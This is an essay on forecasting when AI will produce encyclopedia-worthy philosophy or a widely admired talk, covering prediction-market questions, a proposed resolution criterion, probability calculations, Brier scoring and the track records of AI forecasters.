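### Encyclopedia-worthy philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that good AI philosophy is reasonably likely. He says the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, so it is less clear how an AI would come to know them. Forecasters therefore have to rely on human judges.

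The most careful attempt is Jacob Pfau's Manifold question, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* Pfau planned to recruit three judges in late 2025 who had or were studying for a philosophy degree. Each would read short summaries of four ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of each. The AI would pass if at least two of the three judges ranked its idea third or better.

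Every summary would also describe the closest earlier work that Pfau could find, so that a judge could assess how much the idea added. For an idea from the encyclopedia, this meant work published before the idea itself, and for the AI's idea, it meant anything that existed before the model produced it. One of Pfau's examples was the move from evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that would be the best news, to causal decision theory, under which they should choose the act that would bring about the best results. Without seeing the earlier theory, a reader may think the inventor of causal decision theory had to start from nothing.

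This is a good way to test novelty, and forecasters could use it for talks and essays too, but the result depends on how well someone searches for earlier versions of an idea. The encyclopedia already describes where its ideas came from, while the closest precedent for an AI's idea might be in a forgotten article from 1974. If Pfau missed that article, the AI's idea would look more original than it was.

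The judges also had to be unfamiliar with the encyclopedia ideas, so that they wouldn't rank one highly because they recognised it as famous. This means that the AI competes mainly against lesser-known work, and if a judge has read widely, only obscure ideas are left to choose from. A commenter worried that Pfau might pick dull entries, so Pfau changed the rules to have the judges choose and summarise the ideas for one another.

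The pass mark was low. If the three judges ranked the four ideas at random, the AI would have a 75 percent chance of avoiding last place with each judge, and about an 84 percent chance of passing overall. Yet the price was only 26 percent in late 2024, and Manifold showed 16 percent in mid-December 2025. If traders were sure that Pfau would hold the test and treated the judges as independent, 16 percent would mean they thought each judge had about a 75 percent chance of ranking the AI's idea last.

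The market was due to close on 2 January 2026, but Manifold still showed it as unresolved in February, at 15 percent. There seems to be no published result, so we can't yet tell whether the low price was right. Pfau's method would still work, and today's models are much better than those of 2025.

### Two looser questions about philosophy

The probability on Manifold's *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?* was much higher, at 82 percent in December 2024, and had risen to 86 percent by July 2025. The question, which has not closed, resolves yes if more than 30 percent of the site's users in a poll, or "a significant fraction of academia", consider an AI's work a novel philosophical theory, framework or way of thinking.

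The later deadline explains part of the gap between this price and the one for Pfau's question, but the criterion probably explains more. An AI could satisfy the criterion even if 69 percent of the users in the poll thought its theory was old or hardly a theory. The theory also doesn't have to be good, whereas Pfau's judges had to be impressed.

In a comment on this question, Pfau predicted that the first clever-sounding philosophy by an AI would get a lot of attention despite being poor. He thought good AI philosophy would arrive one to three years later and get less attention. If he is right, a poll held during the first wave of excitement would resolve the question too early, based on poor work. The 2014 prize for a TED talk had the same weakness.

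Timothy Scriven's Manifold question, *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write*, relies on experts to judge the work. An AI must write an original article of at least 3,000 words and have it accepted by one of 26 well-regarded philosophy journals. The editor and reviewers must not know that an AI wrote it, and people may not help with the content or suggest the topic. The market's probability was 49 percent in April 2025 and 45 percent that June. No known article has met the terms, and two years remain.

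The AI has to find its own question because nobody may suggest a topic, which makes this a stricter test of originality than most of the year's mathematics. But the rules allow any number of attempts. If each submission independently had a 3 percent chance of acceptance, 30 submissions would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one acceptance. The first acceptance will therefore probably come well before AI can reliably write a good philosophy paper.

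As with the question about a curated LessWrong post, somebody would have to hide the AI's authorship and reveal it afterwards. Scriven allowed for this by counting a paper even if the journal later withdraws it because an AI wrote it. But people may be unwilling to deceive the editors, so a no at the end of 2028 might only mean that nobody tried.

An open contest may provide evidence sooner. The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organised an *AI Philosophy Competition* for essays that are mainly AI-generated, with $11,000 in prizes. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other leading philosophers, and entrants have to explain how they produced their essays. An AI-generated essay is bound to win, so the judges' comments will matter more than which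 essay they choose. If several judges said they had learned something from the winning essay, that would be stronger evidence than any of these prices.

### Is a talk more like philosophy or a theorem?

A talk is probably more like philosophy than mathematics. Most talks defend a claim that no program can check, such as that schools should teach differently or that loneliness has a neglected cause, and the speaker usually chooses the question as well as the answer. AI's record in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it would do either, since its best-known results answered questions that people had asked.

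A checker also makes it far easier to find successes. OpenAI's model failed on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but a computer could confirm its proofs for many of the rest. Philosophical essays have no such checker, so somebody would have to read them all to find the few excellent ones, and other readers might disagree with the choices.

But an AI could give a talk about a theorem. It could explain to mathematicians why Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, using a proof that the same kind of model discovered. The idea would be new, a computer or the audience could confirm that it was right, and the listeners would already care about the question. The AI would only have to explain the proof well. AIs still seem to be weak at this, but it is surely easier than discovering the proof. Nobody could yet give such a talk about the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows what the main idea of a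 proof would be.

Mathematics also involves judgements that no program can check, such as which definition is worth making or which analogy is worth pursuing. Litt noted in February that it was still unclear how good models were at making them. Many talks also report experiments that other people can repeat. The useful distinction is between talks whose central claim someone can verify and talks that depend on the audience's judgement of an argument. AI could plausibly reach the milestone very soon if a talk about a proof to a specialist audience counts. The philosophy questions are a better guide if the talk must persuade a general audience of a new idea about how to live or how society works, but nobody has yet published results from any of those tests.

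## How to build a forecast for an AI talk that people praise

Anyone who wants to forecast an admired AI talk has to design a test for it as well as predict the result.

### A resolution criterion

A usable criterion for the milestone might read:

> By 31 December 2030, a public conference presents a talk of 10 to 18 minutes that an AI system wrote under these conditions. The system uses only models that were open to the public before the organisers listed the possible subjects. People may write one general prompt of up to 500 words before they know the subject, but they may not suggest ideas, choose among drafts or edit the text. The organisers draw the subject by lot from a secret list of 100 and reveal it 24 hours before the script is due. They publish the prompt and a complete log of what the system read and wrote, and an outside reviewer confirms that the script came from that run. Before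 the talk, 20 specialists read the script and the transcripts of four TED talks from 2019 on related subjects, without knowing who or what wrote any of them. Researchers spend equal time searching for earlier sources of each text's main idea, and the specialists see the results before they rank the five texts for new and important ideas. At least 13 specialists rank the AI's script first or second. The reviewer has until 30 June 2031 to confirm that the talk met these conditions. If the reviewer can't confirm it, or nobody holds the trial, the question resolves no.

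Applause plays no part, because an ovation for one of the first AI talks would be weak evidence about its ideas.

The limits on human help prevent a speechwriter from supplying the ideas. The criterion allows a general prompt because somebody has to start the system, but a person who doesn't know the subject can hardly put the talk's argument in it. The model must be public because a company could otherwise pay experts to write thousands of original ideas and train a special model on them.

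The published log prevents disputes like those over the literary prizes, where investigators had to work out from old drafts how an author had written a story. It also lets other people rerun the prompt. If 50 more runs produce nothing as good, the winning script was probably lucky.

Keeping the subject secret prevents a team from hiring people to script a talk on every topic in advance, which the 2014 sample rules would have allowed.

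Blind ranking keeps excitement about a talking machine from raising the score, and keeps the prejudice found in the experiments on AI labels from lowering it.

The other talks come from 2019, when hardly anyone used a language model to write one, so the human standard stays fixed. But a specialist might recognise a famous talk, or identify the AI's script because it mentions an event from 2028. The organisers should replace any specialist who recognises a talk and have one editor remove dates and greetings from all five texts.

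The pass mark makes an AI unlikely to succeed by luck. If the specialists ranked the texts at random, each would have a 40 percent chance of putting the AI's script in the top two, and there would be only about a 2 percent chance that 13 or more of the 20 did. With random rankings, an AI would have passed Pfau's philosophy test 84 percent of the time. If each specialist had a 65 percent chance of putting the AI's script in the top two, it would pass about 60 percent of the time. The AI therefore has to do clearly better than a typical TED talk from 2019, which seems right for a talk that people admire.

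The search for earlier sources prevents specialists from praising an old idea that they don't know. Researchers spend equal time on each text because they might otherwise search harder for the sources of one they suspect an AI wrote.

The deadline stops a forecaster from claiming forever that the talk is still to come. The extra six months allow for a trial held in December 2030.

Most of these conditions have already worked in mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. Each system had 24 hours, no human input and only one attempt at each problem (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). About 30 referees graded the anonymised answers separately for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work, and the organisers published the prompts, logs and referees' reports.

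The results also support the search for sources. The referees found adequate citations in only four of the ten answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so we can't rely on an AI to disclose where its main idea came from. However, the referees could compare each answer with a human solution, and judges of a talk would have no equivalent.

### From capability to a public event

A forecaster can estimate the chance that this question resolves yes by dividing the question into steps. The numbers below are illustrative, and each assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

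| Step, by the deadline | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| An AI system can write scripts that are good enough in a fair share of attempts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A conference invites an AI to give a talk under these rules | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The reviewer verifies that the AI wrote the script | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Enough specialists praise the script | 0.4 | 0.084 |

The public event has about an 8 percent chance, although this forecaster thinks AI will probably be able to write the talk.

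The median dates for the capability and the event could therefore be decades apart. The forecaster's median for the capability is before the end of 2030. But even if she became certain that AI could write the talk, the chance of the event would rise only to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the other three probabilities would each have to be about 79 percent. A much better model could move the capability date several years earlier without leading any conference to hold the trial.

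The probabilities have to be conditional. A conference is more likely to invite an AI in a world where AI can write a good talk, so the 0.5 should be higher than the overall chance of an invitation. Multiplying by the overall chance would give too low an answer.

Small mistakes also add up, and raising each of the four numbers by 0.1 doubles the result, to about 17 percent. The calculation assumes one talk. Suppose instead that any conference that tries this invites three AI speakers, each with an independent 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4) of passing the last two steps. The chance that at least one passes both is then 1 − 0.76³, or 56 percent, and the chance of the event becomes about 20 percent.

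Some AI forecasting systems also reason in steps. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. Its estimate was 7 percent. Researchers would have to overcome the biology of more than 200 viruses, finish trials in time and persuade people to use the product, and someone would have to measure the drop. Measuring the drop is a separate step from making a medicine that works, just as verifying who wrote a talk is separate from judging whether it is good. A rival company's system gave 8.8 percent and a human expert gave 5 to 10 percent. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have overlooked the same thing.

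### Choosing among drafts

The capability step is hard to estimate partly because one AI can write hundreds of scripts. If each draft has a chance q of being excellent and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one excellent draft among N is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.01 and N = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

The result is much lower if the drafts resemble one another, as the AI essays did in the study of argument collapse. Suppose the 200 drafts contain only ten different ideas, and a draft can be excellent only if its idea is excellent. If each idea has a 1 percent chance of being excellent, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent.

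The chance of success also depends on the subject. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance per draft on half of all subjects and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1 percent, but 200 drafts now give a 98 percent chance on half the subjects and zero on the others, or 49 percent overall. A forecaster who put the average into the formula would get 87 percent, which is far too high.

An excellent draft also helps only if somebody can find it. Suppose two of the 200 drafts are excellent, and a selector passes half of the excellent drafts but only 5 percent of the others. On average it passes one excellent draft and about ten ordinary ones. A draft picked at random from these would be excellent only about 9 percent of the time, even though the selector is ten times as likely to pass an excellent draft as an ordinary one.

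If a person picks the talk from the AI's drafts, the talk reflects that person's taste. Even if she adds no words or ideas, choosing the best of 200 drafts could raise the chance of an excellent talk from 1 percent to as much as 87 percent. A success would then show that the AI can produce an excellent talk among many poor ones and that she can recognise it. The proposed criterion bans human selection because the milestone is about what the AI can do alone.

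The criterion lets the AI write and reject as many drafts as it likes in 24 hours, but the AI has to choose the final one itself, as a human speaker does. This answers a possible objection that ruling out human selection is unfair because TED's organisers chose the 2019 speakers from many candidates and those speakers presumably threw away drafts.

First Proof provides some evidence on how much extra computing helps when no person makes any choices. ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. A single query to GPT-6 Astra for each problem solved seven, for $36 in total. The extra computing produced more correct proofs but did not fix the writing, since a third of ProofCouncil's answers still got negative average scores for exposition. We would expect this if models recognise correct proofs more reliably than clear explanations, but ten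 problems are too few to establish that they do.

### Turning a yearly chance into a date

Some forecasters find it easier to estimate the chance that something will happen in a single year. If that chance is h every year, the median wait in years is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

If the event has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, the median wait is about 3.1 years. The chance that it has happened rises to 36 percent after two years and 49 percent after three. Halving the yearly chance to 10 percent roughly doubles the median wait, to 6.6 years.

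The formula can also be run in reverse, though the result can be odd. An 8.4 percent chance of a public event by the end of 2030, about four years from now, is roughly 2.2 percent a year. At that rate the median wait would be about 32 years, which puts the talk in 2058. Accepting the 8.4 percent isn't enough reason to believe this date, because the forecaster's low number came mostly from a lack of invitations and records, and one organisation could change both by starting an annual contest.

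A constant chance over time is a bad assumption when the causes of an event are changing. AI systems are improving, so the chance that one can write the talk should rise each year. Invitations might become more common as the talks get better, or less common once an AI speaker is no longer a novelty. If the talk would be given at a yearly conference, the whole chance for each year also falls in the week of that conference.

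The assumption is also bad when the forecaster does not know the true rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that organisers are interested, which would give the talk a 40 percent chance each year, and a 50 percent chance that they will never allow it. Her estimate for the first year is still 20 percent, but her total across all years can never rise above 50 percent. After three years without a talk, she should think it more likely that organisers will never allow one, and her estimate for the fourth year should fall to about 7 percent.

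### The Brier score

Once a question resolves, a forecaster can calculate how good the forecast was. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

For example, AI did not solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, so McLau's forecast of 60 percent scores (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. Someone who had said 10 percent would have scored 0.01. McLau gets no credit under the Brier score for being only about nine months early. Asking for a probability for each of several years would correct for this, because a forecaster who was slightly early would score badly on one year and well on the rest.

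Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the talk has an 8.4 percent chance and says so has an expected score of about 0.077. If she rounds her forecast down to zero to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.084. That difference is tiny, and one result would hardly show whether she was right to say 8 percent instead of 3 or 15. Average scores don't mean much until many questions have resolved, and there will be very few questions about admired AI talks.

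### Checking the forecast against track records

A forecast of the talk can't be scored for years, so the next best check is how accurate other forecasts about AI have been. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor found that nine of the twelve predictions she evaluated about 2025 overestimated AI's progress. One person expected AI to score 75 percent by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but the best score she found was 37.2 percent. The clearest exception was Taylor's own prediction that AI would keep failing a type of word puzzle, which it learned to solve.

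Taylor warned that her sample had a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect impressive progress. Suppose 20 people in a group of 200 expect a breakthrough next year, and half of them post a prediction about it. The other 180 don't expect one, and nine of them post. Of the 19 published predictions, 10 will be for a breakthrough. If none comes, a reviewer will find that most of the published predictions were too optimistic, even though 90% of the group was right.

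Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached the opposite conclusion. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had joined a panel whose organisers put set questions to experts, superforecasters and the public, so people who expected little progress still had to give a number. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Ajeya Cotra also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, as she admitted in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

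Both reviews can be right. Taylor counted predictions that had failed by the end of 2025, and some of them came true soon afterwards. Todd, who had ten more months of results, suggested that a reader would have done well to assume that anything the heads of AI companies expected within six months would take six to eighteen months.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast progress, shows how to use a track record to adjust a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as their scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75 percent. At that speed, something they expected to take three years would take four. Simon and Newell's chess prediction needed a much larger correction, a factor of about four.

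But an adjustment based on such forecasts may not suit a talk. Most tasks in these track records, like Cotra's, are easy to specify. Nobody has a program that can tell whether an idea is worth hearing, so developers can't train a model to give talks as directly as they can train it on tasks that a program can mark.

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI performs far worse on even ordinary work at AI companies than its test scores suggest. A common measure of progress is the length of task that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Naam found that estimates based on test scores were 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. The companies may define tasks and success differently from the tests, which could explain part of the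 gap.

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026. In that case, progress on well-specified problems did carry over to original work, although a computer can check a proof.

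### AI systems as forecasters

A forecaster could also ask an AI to predict how the talk will be received. The best AI systems now predict ordinary news events about as well as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, uses an adjusted Brier score in which higher is better. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster who always answered 50 percent would score 50, and one who was always certain and always right would score 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models with no special preparation score just over 61.

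The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that the two would be equal in late 2026. That projection was quite good, since the institute announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

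However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so people and AI systems answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable.

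It does not apply to the tournaments on Metaculus, where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 20.03 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is far too small to show that the people were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of the top ten.

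Most of these questions concern events a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A forecast of the talk differs partly because three of the four probabilities in the illustrative chain are conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and are preparing a new test.

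AI systems and superforecasters have also been too cautious in forecasting AI's progress. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5 percent. AI did solve one, so the Brier score for that forecast is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. One miss is weak evidence, but Alexander writes that they have underestimated AI's progress every year.

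The instructions given to some systems may also make their forecasts of AI progress too low. In its standard prompt for comparing models, Metaculus tells them to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for forecasting elections and car sales, but it may not suit a field in which the best FrontierMath score went from 40 to 94 percent in nine months.

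In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville writes that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after arguing that they could not compete with them. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also lists remaining faults, including overconfidence and mistakes with probability. A user can catch some of those mistakes by asking about each step of the talk separately and then about the whole event. Suppose a system gives 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for the steps, which multiply to about 8 percent, but gives 25 percent for the event. Either one of its numbers is wrong or the 25 percent includes a route to the talk that the steps leave out.
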